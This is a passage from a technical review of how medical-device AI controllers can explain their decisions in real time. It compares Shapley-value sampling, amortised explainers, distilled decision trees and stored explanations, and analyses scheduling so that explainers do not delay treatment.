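Zhu and colleagues' own experiments are better controlled but compare trees only with other trees. On 106 seizures in 11 patients, eight trees of varying depth responded in 0.86 seconds on average, against 2.12 for eight trees of equal maximum depth, and lost less than 3% in sensitivity and 1% in specificity. The researchers also evaluated a single tree that tests a weighted sum of features at each branch. Across seizure and tremor detection, it needed a seventh of the memory of a standard set of trees and less than a tenth of the power. Each decision uses at most four linear detectors,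 so an analyst can print the terms of each. These results show that a designer can make readable detectors faster and smaller, but not whether a neural network would have caught more seizures in the same patients. Zhu and colleagues say the benefits of deep learning in implants need further study.

A manufacturer could settle the question for its own device before the clinical trial by training a linear detector, a small set of trees and a neural network on the same recordings, then testing all three on later recordings from the same patients. The test would count missed events and false alarms and measure delay. If the network's advantage is too small to matter to patients, the readable model is the better choice, because its explanations are exact and take almost no extra work for as long as the device is in use. If the advantage is large, the manufacturer has good reason to accept the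 network, and should build the copy with matching rounding while the engineers who did the conversion are still available.

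## Choosing an explainer prepared in advance

A developer who can't get a gradient from the deployed model can still run it on altered inputs and record how the output changes. Shapley values can be computed this way, but they take so many runs that the explanation may arrive long after the decision. To avoid this delay, the developer can do most of the runs in advance and use them to train a second network that predicts the attributions, fit a simpler model that people read in place of the deployed one, or store finished explanations. None of this changes the validated model, but the preparation may not have covered the input that someone later asks about.

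### Why Shapley values take so long

Applying the Shapley formula directly to a model with $n$ inputs requires computing $f(S)$, the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values, for all $2^n$ subsets $S$ of the inputs. Decision trees allow a shortcut, but a neural network generally has to run on each subset.

Suppose one run of the model takes 10 milliseconds and missing inputs are replaced with a fixed baseline, so each set of inputs needs one run. Eight inputs then take 256 runs, or 2.6 seconds. Sixteen take 65,536 runs, or 11 minutes, and twenty take almost three hours. An analyst who replays a controller with eight band powers can therefore compute the exact values. A network that reads one second of raw signal from four channels, at 250 samples a second, has 1,000 inputs and about 10^301 sets, which is too many to run.

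Sampling makes the calculation possible by averaging over a few random orders. For each order, the program adds the inputs one at a time, which takes $n + 1$ runs. With twenty inputs, 2,000 runs cover 95 orders and take 20 seconds. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as long. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this rate on a synthetic signal, where the noise left after 128 orders was about 14% of the average attribution. Twenty seconds is a small part of an insulin pump's cycle, but a stimulator running at 10 Hz makes 200 decisions in that time.

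KernelSHAP, the usual all-purpose method, spends its runs differently. It tries random sets and then looks for the attributions whose sums best match the outputs:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} w(S) \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Here $v(S) = f(S) - f(\emptyset)$ is how far the inputs in $S$ move the output from its baseline. The attributions must also add up to $v(M)$, the movement caused by the full set of inputs $M$. If the program tries every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The weight $w(S)$ is largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs.

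### Training a network to predict the attributions

KernelSHAP solves this fitting problem from scratch for every reading. An amortised explainer solves it once, in advance, for all the readings that the device is likely to meet. The best-known one is FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues published in 2022. It is a neural network $\Phi$ that takes a reading $x$ and outputs one attribution per input. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

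$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,S} \Bigl[ \Bigl( v_x(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Phi_i(x; \theta) \Bigr)^2 \Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recorded readings and over random sets, drawn in proportion to $w(S)$.

Training uses recorded readings and doesn't require computing Shapley values for any of them. In each step, the program picks a reading and a random set of its inputs to keep, moves the rest to their baselines, and runs the deployed model. It also runs the explainer on the full reading and adds up the attributions of the inputs it kept. It then adjusts the explainer based on the gap between that sum and the actual change in the model's output. If the explainer minimized the average squared gap for every reading, while its attributions always added up to $v(M)$, it would output the Shapley values.

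The network's raw attributions add up only roughly to $v(M)$, so FastSHAP spreads the difference evenly over the inputs, both during training and afterwards. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, who use the same method to put a value on training data, write the correction as

$$\hat{\phi}_i \leftarrow \hat{\phi}_i + \frac{1}{n} \Bigl( v(M) - \sum_j \hat{\phi}_j \Bigr).$$

Suppose a stimulator's output has risen by 0.60, and the explainer attributes 0.50 to beta power, 0.20 to the still wrist and -0.25 to the late hour. These add up to 0.45, so the explainer splits the missing 0.15 equally among the three inputs, which makes the final attributions 0.55, 0.25 and -0.20. The total is now correct, but the explainer would have added 0.05 even to an input that the model ignores. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

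At run time, the explainer needs one pass, plus the model's outputs for the reading and the baseline. The device has already computed the output for the reading, and the output for the baseline never changes if the baseline is fixed.

The method suits a deployed model that runs in low-precision integers, because training the explainer uses only the model's outputs. The developer can train the explainer on a spare unit of the device, or on other hardware that produces identical outputs, and doesn't have to build a copy of the model with a usable gradient.

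Training does not reveal how accurate the explainer has become. Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025), in *FW-Shapley*, prove for their version of the loss that the average error is at most

$$\sqrt{\sigma \bigl( \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^* \bigr)},$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that the exact values would have. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is usually above zero, because one number per input can't reproduce the way inputs interact. Finding it would mean computing the exact values that the explainer was supposed to make unnecessary. The limit also applies to the average over all readings. If one reading in ten thousand comes from a seizure, the explainer can be badly wrong about seizures and still have a small average error.

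### Speed gained and accuracy lost

Panda and colleagues timed their explainer, *FW-Shapley*, on an NVIDIA GTX 1080, an older graphics card. It took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 photographs of house numbers, compared with 147 seconds for integrated gradients, 18 for Grad-CAM and 11 for the plain gradient. FastSHAP, the method it builds on, also took 1.42 seconds. *FW-Shapley* produces different attributions from FastSHAP because it gives more weight to small or to large sets of inputs. The time of 1.42 milliseconds per image is an average over the 1,000 images, not the delay of a single explanation.

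The evidence for accuracy is indirect. Exact values were infeasible to compute for images of this size, so Panda and colleagues kept only the pixels that each method ranked highest and checked whether the classifier still gave the right answer. On this measure, *FW-Shapley* beat FastSHAP by 27% on average. Weighted Shapley values need not add up to the model's output, although a developer can train the explainer to bring their sum closer to it. The researchers also trained another network to imitate how the classifier would behave with pixels missing. The explainer learned from this imitation, so any mistakes in it can enter the attributions. A developer can avoid this by running the deployed model itself on inputs moved to their baselines, but this may feed the model signals unlike any it has processed before.

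*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on accuracy, though for a subject far from medicine. It explains neural operators, networks that predict physical quantities such as air flow from values at many points in space. FastSHAP needs the same points every time, whereas one trained *OperatorSHAP* explainer can handle different numbers and positions of points. The researchers compared it with reference values computed from 300,000 model runs. The results below are medians for the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow. The three middle columns give the correlation with the reference, and the last gives the size of *OperatorSHAP*'s error divided by the size of the reference attributions.

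| Inputs | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | *OperatorSHAP* | *OperatorSHAP* relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 256 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 20% |
| 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 | 48% |

KernelSHAP had 1,024 model runs for each of the smaller sizes and 2,048 for the largest, which is about the number of inputs in one second of raw signal from the four-channel stimulator. At the largest size, KernelSHAP's output was close to noise. *OperatorSHAP* still found roughly the right pattern, but its numbers were off by about half. With errors that large, a clinician could rely on such an explanation to show which part of a signal mattered, but not to show that this part caused 0.5 of a 0.6 rise.

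Integrated gradients did at least as well as *OperatorSHAP* at every size in this example. Stiller and colleagues say that it performed similarly on most of their problems because the outputs were close to a simple sum of effects. *OperatorSHAP*, the amortised explainer, was only slightly faster. With 256 inputs, integrated gradients took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long to reach the same score, and on two problems it never reached it. KernelSHAP, which uses sampling, was far slower, taking about 950 times as long as *OperatorSHAP* on a shallow-water problem. But KernelSHAP remained more accurate for air flow around a cylinder, where the measuring points differ from case to case. With 64 regions as inputs, its correlation was 0.991, compared with 0.946 for *OperatorSHAP*.

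Another experiment by Stiller and colleagues is more relevant to a device that compares its output with a threshold. They replaced the predicted value with a yes-or-no decision and explained that decision. The decision's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients attributed zero to every input. *OperatorSHAP*, trained for this task, reached a correlation of 0.990 with 64 inputs, compared with 0.855 for KernelSHAP. The advantage should carry over to integer models, whose outputs also change in steps.

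The fast variant of *GRAIL* is the closest of these explainers to a medical device, since one of its test cases is a network that classifies heartbeats from an electrocardiogram. It attributes the output to named parts of the beat, such as the tall spike when the ventricles contract, rather than to single samples. The exact method, which fills in missing parts with realistic generated signal, took 12.55 seconds per beat.

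Menadjiev and colleagues trained two different networks to replace it and called both GRAIL-fast. Their faithfulness score is a correlation between the importance an explainer assigns to each part and the model's response when that part is missing.

| Explainer for one heartbeat | Median time | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 12.55 s | 0.828 |
| Network trained on the exact method's attributions | 0.035 s | 0.776 |
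| Network trained with the FastSHAP loss | 0.006 s | 0.556 |

The slower network is about 360 times as fast as the exact method and loses little accuracy. The faster one is about 2,000 times as fast, but it is hard to recommend because the best of four older methods scored 0.646. The paper's main text pairs the roughly thousandfold speed-up with the score of 0.556 and describes this as tracking the exact method, which is generous. Neither network has both the speed of the faster one and the accuracy of the slower one.

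The 35 milliseconds include extra runs of the classifier, because the explainer first blanks out stretches of the signal to see how the classifier's output changes. On a device, the explainer would need its own network and a separate copy of the classifier. The medians don't reflect a delay of about 1.6 seconds before the first explanation in each run, so a developer would have to start the explainer early and keep it loaded.

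In a separate test on synthetic signals with little structure, the network trained with the FastSHAP loss scored -0.183, which is worse than a random ranking would score on average. The corrected attributions still added up to the right total, to within 10⁻¹⁴. Menadjiev and colleagues suspected that they had trained the network on the wrong kind of missing signal, but retraining it on the kind used in the scoring hardly changed the score. They conclude that the classifier's response to a replaced region was close to noise in these signals, which left little for a single-pass explainer to learn. A developer should therefore test an amortised explainer on the device's own signals, including the quiet ones.

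### When the preparation pays off

According to Stiller and colleagues, training an explainer takes so many runs of the model that it saves work only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. If a device explains every decision, a 10 Hz stimulator reaches that number in 18 minutes to 10 hours, and an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle reaches it in 38 days to three and a half years. A manufacturer can shorten this time a great deal by sharing one explainer among all the patients whose devices run the same model. If each patient's model has different weights, each patient needs a different explainer.

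The count starts again whenever the model changes. Stiller and colleagues admit that few people outside industry need that many explanations of an unchanged model. A validated medical device is a good candidate because its manufacturer has strong reasons not to change the model. A device that adapts in use, such as the CamAPS FX, is a poor candidate because the explainer could go on describing the controller's old behaviour. The developer could prevent this by making the patient's current insulin sensitivity one of the explainer's inputs and varying it during training.

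The case for an amortised explainer is weak for many devices. If analysts replay only a few decisions a month, they can wait for sampling, whose error they can reduce by running it longer. An amortised explainer is useful when someone needs explanations within seconds for a model with many inputs, or wants to search months of recordings for decisions with similar causes.

### Building the attributions into the predictor

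A single network can also produce the prediction and the attributions together. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, do this with ShapPFN, a network that makes predictions about tables of data it has not seen before. For a row $x$ with $F$ columns, its output is

$$f_\theta(x) = \text{base} + \sum_{j=1}^{F} \phi_j(x).$$

This has the form of a linear detector, except that each $\phi_j$ can depend on all the columns. The terms add up to the prediction by construction, but that alone doesn't make them Shapley values, so Sena and Azevedo add a training penalty much like the FastSHAP loss. The penalty raised the average $R^2$ between the terms and KernelSHAP's attributions from 0.179 to 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match, although the terms added up exactly in both cases.

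The paper reports that ShapPFN is over 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP, with average times of 0.06 and 610 seconds. Those averages imply a speed-up of about 10,000 times. The lower figure is based on the geometric mean of the speed-ups on 14 data sets, which is 1,364. Both figures are correct, but neither describes a typical case well, because three data sets account for almost nine-tenths of KernelSHAP's total time and the individual speed-ups range from 88 to 50,063. The comparison also leaves out tables with many columns, because KernelSHAP would have taken too long. The $R^2$ of 0.963 therefore doesn't show how well ShapPFN works on wide tables, and it measures agreement with another approximation.

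ShapPFN is no use to a manufacturer whose model has already passed a trial, because its explanations come from a new predictor. On a benchmark data set about diseased trees, ShapPFN scored 0.852 for telling classes apart, while a similar network without built-in attributions scored 0.927. On one about credit risk, ShapPFN scored 0.822 and the other network 0.762. A regulator might miss these differences by looking only at the average over all the data sets, which was 0.848 for both networks.

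For a device still in development, the design is worth including when comparing readable and unreadable controllers. The trial would then validate the predictor and its attributions together, and the device would never need a separate explainer. Sena and Azevedo tested the design on classifying tabular data, so a developer would have to find out whether it works for a controller.

### Distilling a controller into a tree

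An attribution explains one decision, whereas a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, gives people rules they can read before any decision happens. To distil a tree from a controller, the developer runs the deployed model on recorded inputs and collects its outputs. The training algorithm then tries yes-or-no questions about the inputs and keeps the one that best separates the controller's different actions. It repeats this in each branch and stops while the tree is still small enough for people to follow.

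The tree has to learn from the controller's outputs, not from what would have been best for the patient. If the controller raises the current when it shouldn't, a good surrogate does too. If the controller has memory, the tree also needs some of the controller's internal state as input, because the same readings can produce different outputs depending on what came before.

The usual measure of success is agreement on recordings that the tree did not learn from, preferably from other patients. If $T(x_t)$ is the tree's action and $D(x_t)$ the device's, then over $N$ readings

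$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[ T(x_t) = D(x_t) \bigr].$$

For a continuous dose, developers can use the average difference or $R^2$ instead.

At ten readings a second, 95% agreement means an average of one wrong explanation every two seconds. The mistakes can also fall on the decisions that matter most. Suppose a device raises the current on 2,000 of 100,000 readings. A tree that always answers "no change" has 98% agreement but explains none of the raises. Another tree, with 95% agreement, might reproduce only 800 of the raises and predict 3,800 others that never happened. The rules it gives a clinician for raising the current would be wrong more than four times out of five.

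Mistakes also collect near the controller's threshold. Take a detector that stimulates when two inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. Its boundary is a diagonal line. A tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With $k$ equal steps, the staircase misclassifies $1/(4k)$ of all readings. With five steps, the tree agrees with the detector on 95% of readings, and every mistake lies where the sum is within 0.1 of the threshold. That strip contains 19% of readings, and the tree is wrong on about 26% of them. Feedback can hold a device's signal near its threshold for much of the day, and agreement in use would then be well below 95%. Twenty-five steps would raise agreement to 99% on evenly spread readings, but the tree would have fifty endpoints instead of ten, which few people would find readable.

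For these reasons, a developer should report agreement separately for each action and for readings near the threshold. The training recordings should include extra examples of rare decisions. Before showing the tree's explanation of a decision, the software should check that the tree and the device chose the same action, and withhold the explanation if they didn't. Even when the actions match, the tree may have chosen its action for a different reason. Rudin's objection that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere still applies in full, and the check removes only the errors that change the action.

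### A neural network that imitates an insulin controller

Distillation can also go from a more understandable controller to a less understandable one. Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive insulin controller, then used it to set the doses. They did this to save computation, since predictive control has to search for the best dose in every cycle, while the network produces one in a single pass.

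This is the pilot trial from the review by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, in which the network came close to matching predictive control with one-sixth of the computation. In this crossover trial, the same patients used both controllers. Time in range differed by 1.4 percentage points, or about 20 minutes a day. The trial was too small and short to establish whether that difference is real, and it probably included few of the rare situations in which an imitation is most likely to fail, such as a sensor fault during exercise.

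Time in range also does not measure how closely two controllers agree. Glucose responds slowly, and a controller that gives slightly too little insulin in one cycle can make up for it in the next, so two controllers can achieve the same time in range with different doses. In a trial, each controller's doses change the readings it receives next, so the two controllers soon have different inputs. To measure agreement, a developer has to give both controllers the same recorded inputs and compare their doses one by one, reporting results for low and falling glucose separately.

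The network in such a pump is a new controller and needs its own validation, however closely it follows the old one. But it has an unusual advantage when it comes to explanation, because the original controller still exists and contains a forecast of the patient's glucose. An analyst could replay both controllers on the same recording. If the doses match, the forecast offers a plausible explanation of the dose, for instance that glucose would otherwise have passed the upper limit within the hour. If they don't match, the original can't explain the network's decision. Even when they match, the forecast only shows how the original controller reached the dose, since nothing in the training forces the network to compute a forecast.

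### Storing finished explanations

A local surrogate covers only readings similar to the one in question, so a simple tree can follow the model more closely there than a small tree that has to cover every situation the controller faces. But each explanation needs its own tree and many runs of the model, which delays it. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (Russo, Metta and colleagues, 2025) presents POEM, a method that reduces this delay by building the trees in advance. POEM explains image classifiers and builds on ABELE, an older and slower method.

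In the offline stage, a network called an autoencoder compresses up to 5,000 example images into four or eight numbers each. For each image, ABELE then generates many variations, has the classifier label them, and fits a decision tree to the labels. POEM stores the compressed image, the region covered by the variations, and the tree.

When a new image arrives, POEM compresses it and looks for the nearest stored example that meets three conditions:

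1. The classifier gives the new image and the stored example the same label.
2. The new image lies inside the region covered by the stored variations.
3. Both follow the same branch of the stored tree.

If the nearest example doesn't meet the conditions, POEM tries the next nearest. Once it finds a match, it uses the stored tree to generate two kinds of image: some that differ markedly from the new image but get the same label, and some that resemble it but get a different one. These show the user how much an image can vary and still get the same label, and which changes would have altered the label. If no example matches, POEM runs ABELE on the new image and adds the result to the store.

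With 5,000 stored examples, POEM found a match for 96% to 99% of images of handwritten digits and clothing, but for only 72% to 73% of handwritten letters. Letters have 26 classes instead of ten, so each class had fewer examples. POEM took an average of about 13 to 51 seconds per explanation, compared with 230 to 335 seconds for ABELE.

Those averages appear to leave out most of the time that failed searches add. For letters classified by a random forest, 27% of searches failed. At ABELE's average of 334 seconds, those failures alone would add about 90 seconds to the overall mean, but the reported mean is only 35 seconds. The same omission would also explain why the average time fell slightly with 500 stored digits instead of 5,000, even though the share of failures rose from 2% to 13%. If the reported figures cover only the successful searches, a letter takes nearly two minutes on average,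 which is about a third of ABELE's time rather than a tenth.

Filling the store is also slow. At 300 seconds each, 5,000 explanations take 17 days on one computer, although a developer can divide the work across many computers.

POEM is too slow for a stimulator's control cycle even when it finds a match, because it generates new images each time. The average match would fit easily into an insulin pump's five-minute cycle, but many failed searches wouldn't. Russo and colleagues tested only small greyscale images and leave time series and tables for later work, so their idea is more useful for a device than their published software. A controller with eight band powers needs no autoencoder, and it could store precomputed Shapley values instead of trees. At 4 bytes a number, 5,000 readings and their attributions take up 320 kB, and searching them takes a few tens of thousands of multiplications.

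The stored values would be exact for the stored readings but not for the new one. Two readings can have the same label and lie close together even though only one is near the threshold. A developer can limit the error by also requiring the two raw outputs to be nearly equal, but more searches will then fail.

When a search fails, a device should report that no explanation is available yet, save the reading, and let an analyst explain it later by replay. This is safer than POEM's approach of running the slow method at once and adding the result to the store, which would make the explainer's workload jump unpredictably and use up memory. The failures will tend to come from unusual readings, which people are especially likely to ask about. But they also provide information that an amortised explainer does not, since FastSHAP and its successors return confident-looking numbers for any input.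 Russo and colleagues suggest using the number of failed searches as a sign that the incoming data have changed. In an implant, a rising count could point to a shifted lead or a change in the patient's disease, which the clinic could investigate before anyone asks for an explanation.

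## Deciding where and when the explainer runs

An explainer can run inside the control task, as a background task on the same chip, on a second processor in the device, or outside the body on the clinician's programming device, a phone or a cloud server. The developer's choice determines how long the explainer can delay treatment, which battery powers it, and what else stops working if it crashes.

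| Where it runs | Delay to the treatment | Energy | What can go wrong | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | The whole explanation, if the output waits for it | Device battery, usually every cycle | A hang in the explainer stops the treatment | Controller and explainer together always fit in the cycle |
| Background task, same chip | The longest step that nothing can interrupt, plus any slowdown from shared memory | Same computation, same battery | Memory, heat or a power limit slows the controller | The controller's timing with the real explainer at full load |
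| Second processor | Close to none, if the controller never waits for it | Computation plus the second chip's idle power | A fault crosses over through the battery or a shared bus | Neither the link nor the power supply can hold up the controller |
| Outside the body | None from computing; sending data takes some time on the device | Radio | Lost data, a flat phone, no connection | The copy of the model gives the device's own outputs |

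### How long the treatment can be held up

Real-time engineers call the time from the moment a task is ready to run until it finishes its response time. On a processor that always runs the most urgent task first, the longest response time $R$ is

$$R = C + B + \sum_j \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j.$$

$C$ is the longest computing time the task itself needs. $B$ is blocking, the longest time a less urgent task can hold the processor or another resource the task needs. The sum adds the interruptions by more urgent tasks, where task $j$ runs for $C_j$ once every $T_j$, and the brackets mean rounding up. Because $R$ appears on both sides, the engineer starts with $R = C + B$, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the new $R$ until it stops changing.

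Suppose a controller takes 12 ms of a 100 ms cycle, its explainer takes 60 ms, and no task is more urgent than the controller. (These numbers are invented.)

| Arrangement | Calculation | Controller's response time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the control task, before the output | 12 + 60 | 72 ms |
| Background task that the controller can interrupt at any point | 12 | 12 ms |
| Background task with steps of 25 ms that nothing can interrupt | 12 + 25 | 37 ms |

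All three meet a 100 ms deadline, but only the fully interruptible task leaves the response time unchanged. With the 25 ms steps, the treatment can arrive from 12 to 37 ms after the reading, depending on what the explainer is doing, so the explainer adds jitter as well as delay.

The control task can also release its output before running the explainer. The treatment then goes out at 12 ms, although the task doesn't finish until 72 ms. The explainer no longer delays the treatment, but this is still dangerous because the same task can't start the next cycle if the explainer hangs.

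More urgent tasks delay both the controller and the explainer. If the radio runs for 1 ms every 10 ms and has the highest priority, the controller's response time rises from 12 to 14 ms. The interruptible explainer, which must wait for both the radio and the controller, finishes after 80 ms.

A 60 ms explainer that always starts as soon as the controller finishes never blocks anything, because it is done well before the next reading. An explainer can block if it starts late or has more than one cycle's work to do. The controller leaves 88 ms free in each cycle, so an explainer that needs 12 s of computation, as some of the sampling methods do, takes 137 cycles (12,000 / 88 = 136.4) and finishes after about 13.6 s. The device makes a new decision in each of those cycles, so the explainer has to work on its own saved copy of the reading and the internal state, and it can explain at most one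 decision in 137.

If such an explainer runs in 25 ms steps, it can avoid blocking the controller by starting a step only when that step can finish before the next reading. Three steps fit into the 88 ms, so 480 steps take 160 cycles instead of 137, which delays the explanation by 2.3 seconds. This works only if no step takes longer than 25 ms.

### Work that nothing can interrupt

On an ordinary processor core, the operating system can interrupt the explainer almost at once. This is harder on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many calculations in parallel. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most accelerators leave out the circuits for interruption to save space and power. Copying data between the processor's memory and the accelerator's generally can't be interrupted either. The Jetson TX2,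 a small NVIDIA computer, can make only one such copy at a time, so a large copy for the explainer would delay a small one for the controller.

Queues lengthen this delay. As Zou and colleagues describe, the processor puts work for the accelerator into a first-in, first-out queue and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the explainer has queued three steps of 25 ms, the controller's network may have to wait for all three, raising its response time to 87 ms. The developer can prevent this by letting the explainer queue only one step at a time.

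Shorter steps reduce the wait further. If the explainer's longest step is 5 ms instead of 25 ms, the controller's response time falls from 37 ms to 17 ms. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) uses this idea to share a desktop GPU between urgent and less urgent neural networks. Its scheduler divides each network into stages (four for the image classifier ResNet) and lets an urgent network take over only between stages. The stages can't be arbitrarily short, because the processor and GPU have to synchronise at every boundary, and too many boundaries leave the GPU idle.

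In the main tests, Babaei ran two less urgent networks for every urgent one and requested 50% more work than the GPU could handle. No urgent network missed a deadline. Babaei reports this as an observation, not a guarantee, because the scheduler predicts each stage's duration from the slowest recent run, and the next run can be slower. In the settings with the highest throughput, the less urgent networks missed at most about 2% of the deadlines for jobs the scheduler accepted. The scheduler rejects jobs when the GPU is full, so a developer who used such a scheduler for an explainer would have to count rejected explanations as well as late ones.

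### What priorities do not protect

A priority determines which program uses the processor next, but the explainer and the controller also share memory. Like a decision recorder, the explainer can push the controller's weights out of the fast cache. On a chip with several cores, it can also compete for the memory connection while the controller runs. Both effects raise $C$ in the response-time formula, and changing priorities does not lower it.

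If sharing memory makes the controller's calculation take 50% longer, its response time is 18 ms with a fully interruptible explainer and 43 ms with one that runs in steps of 25 ms. The spare time shrinks to 82 ms a cycle, so the 12-second explanation needs at least 147 cycles. A slowdown of this size is plausible. In Swami's tests, the mean time on the ordinary processor more than doubled at 25% load, but that load competed for the cores as well as the memory, and the tests don't separate the two effects.

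A GPU can also run two programs side by side, each on its own part of the chip. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested how well three NVIDIA methods keep such programs apart. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the computing units and the memory in hardware, but only certain larger GPUs have it. Green Contexts, a software method that also works on small Jetson computers, reserve computing units but leave the memory shared. Multi-Process Service (MPS) makes sharing more efficient but does not truly isolate the programs.

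For each of six image networks, the researchers found the highest steady rate at which every run finished within its allotted time. They then kept one copy of the network at that rate, gradually increased the rate of a second copy, and counted how often the first copy exceeded its allotted time.

On the A100, a data-centre GPU, MIG kept overruns close to zero for medium-sized networks. A few occurred with the largest networks when the second copy ran fast, so even hardware partitioning did not fully isolate the two copies. Green Contexts did much worse on the Jetson Orin Nano, probably because of the board's power limit of about 20 watts. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board approached this limit and the clock repeatedly dropped to nearly half its top speed, which slowed both programs even though each had its own computing units. On the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit,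 two programs with the same number of units as on the Nano barely disturbed each other.

The test is harsher than most devices would need, because the first copy had no spare time. A controller that uses 12 ms of a 100 ms cycle could run slightly slower without missing its deadline, although its timing would still change. This difference in load may also explain why Swami saw no effect from running other models on the GPU of a similar board. His network used the GPU for only about a tenth of each cycle, which probably kept the board well below its power limit.

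Dividing the GPU slows the controller even when the explainer is idle. On the Orin Nano, Martín and colleagues ran MobileNetV2 134 times a second (7.5 ms per run) on the whole GPU but only 79 times a second (12.7 ms per run) on half of it. ConvNeXt Large, a much bigger network, went from 33 runs a second to 18. A manufacturer that wants this isolation has to divide the GPU before the clinical trial, because dividing it afterwards would change the controller's timing. A network recompiled for the smaller share might also round differently.

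None of these programs was an explainer, and there is little evidence on newer chips. The tests in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) used a substitute for MIG, which was unavailable on the test system. The results were consistent with interference between programs running at the same time, and a more favourable estimate depended on assuming no interference. The only convincing measurement for a device is one taken with its own controller and explainer running together, on a warm board, at the lowest power setting the device ever uses.

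### Making the explanation optional

If the chip sometimes has no time to spare, the explainer needs a way to stop early. Imprecise computation is a scheduling method that divides a task into a mandatory part, which always runs, and optional parts, which improve the result if time allows. *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to image recognition on a GPU that serves many requests.

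In one scheduling study, researchers grouped each network's layers into stages and added a small classifier at the end of each stage, so the network has an answer after every stage. Each classifier also gives its confidence in that answer, which the scheduler uses to estimate how much another stage would help. The scheduler then drops the stages that would help least. The best estimation method they tried assumes that each stage halves the gap between the current confidence and 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.8 and then 0.9. Because a stage can't be interrupted, the scheduler subtracts the length of one stage from every deadline in advance. They report 10% to 20% higher accuracy than other schedulers, with almost no missed deadlines.

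A medical device can't make any part of its control calculation optional, because its output would then depend on how busy the chip was. The record needed for later replay must also be mandatory, and only the explanation can be optional.

Sampled Shapley values suit this arrangement because the program can stop after any number of orders and still have an estimate. Suppose the model has eight inputs and takes 1 ms of the controller's 12 ms to run. One order takes nine runs, or 9 ms, so nine orders fit into the 88 ms of spare time. If other work leaves only 30 ms, the explainer finishes three, and the typical sampling error is about 1.7 times as large. Integrated gradients can also stop early if the program takes the middle of the path first, then the quarters, then the eighths, rather than working from one end to the other. It then has a rough estimate of the whole path at any stage. With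 either method, the device should report how much of the work it completed, so that a clinician doesn't read a three-order estimate as exact.

Sometimes the scheduler has to drop the explanation altogether. Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, guarantee the deadlines of some neural networks (hard tasks) while others (soft tasks) run when they can. The method has the following steps:

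1. Before the system starts, a program works out a timetable in which every hard task meets its deadline even if each step takes its longest possible time.
2. While the system runs, a scheduler trained by trial and error proposes a better timetable every 5 ms, with soft tasks in the gaps.
3. A separate check accepts the proposal only if the hard tasks will be at least as far along as the original timetable needs them to be, and no later step has to wait.
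4. If the proposal fails, the system follows the original timetable for that stretch and discards the soft work.

The guarantee comes from the check and does not depend on the trained scheduler being reliable. In simulations of six accelerators, no hard task missed its deadline with the check on. With the check off, the trained scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines. On a device that runs at 10 Hz, missing 0.2% would mean 1,728 late cycles a day.

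The soft tasks met fewer of their deadlines, 98% when a new task arrived every 40 ms on average and 81% when one arrived every 10 ms. Totals like these can hide poor results for individual clients. One competing scheduler met about half of all soft deadlines in the busier test but none for at least one client. A device could likewise finish nearly all the explanations for routine decisions but few for the rare increases in dose, so a developer should report the share completed for each kind of decision.

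A scheduler can meet every hard deadline and still change the AI's timing or outputs. The scheduler of Blanco and colleagues may run a hard task earlier than planned, which changes the jitter, or move it to a different accelerator, which can change the last digits of the output. For a validated controller, the developer would have to fix the accelerator and the start time and let the scheduler arrange only the explanations.

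### Explaining inside the loop or after the event

Two designs from computer networking show how differently engineers can count the time an explanation takes. *XAI-on-RAN* counts it as part of the control cycle. The system predicts how fast a phone on a moving robot will receive data, using the same A100 GPU that processes the radio signals. *XAI-on-RAN* gives these average times:

| Explainer | Whole cycle |
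|---|---|
| None | 5.3 ms |
| Attention weights from inside the network | 5.9 ms |
| Attention weights and integrated gradients with five points | 8.1 ms |
| SHAP with 16 samples | about 20.4 ms |

The SHAP figure is an estimate because the researchers timed SHAP offline and never ran it in the live system. Control loops in this part of a phone network take 10 to 100 ms, so even an increase from 5.3 to 8.1 ms was acceptable.

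But the prediction can be used without waiting for the explanation, because the explainer receives a notice and starts work only after the predictor publishes its result. The 8.1 ms is the time until the explanation is ready, and the prediction is available after little more than 5 ms. The table doesn't show whether the explainer delays the next prediction on the shared GPU, or how slow the slowest cycles are, since it gives only means of 100 runs. The attention weights also come from an extra layer in the predictor, which a manufacturer couldn't add to a validated model.

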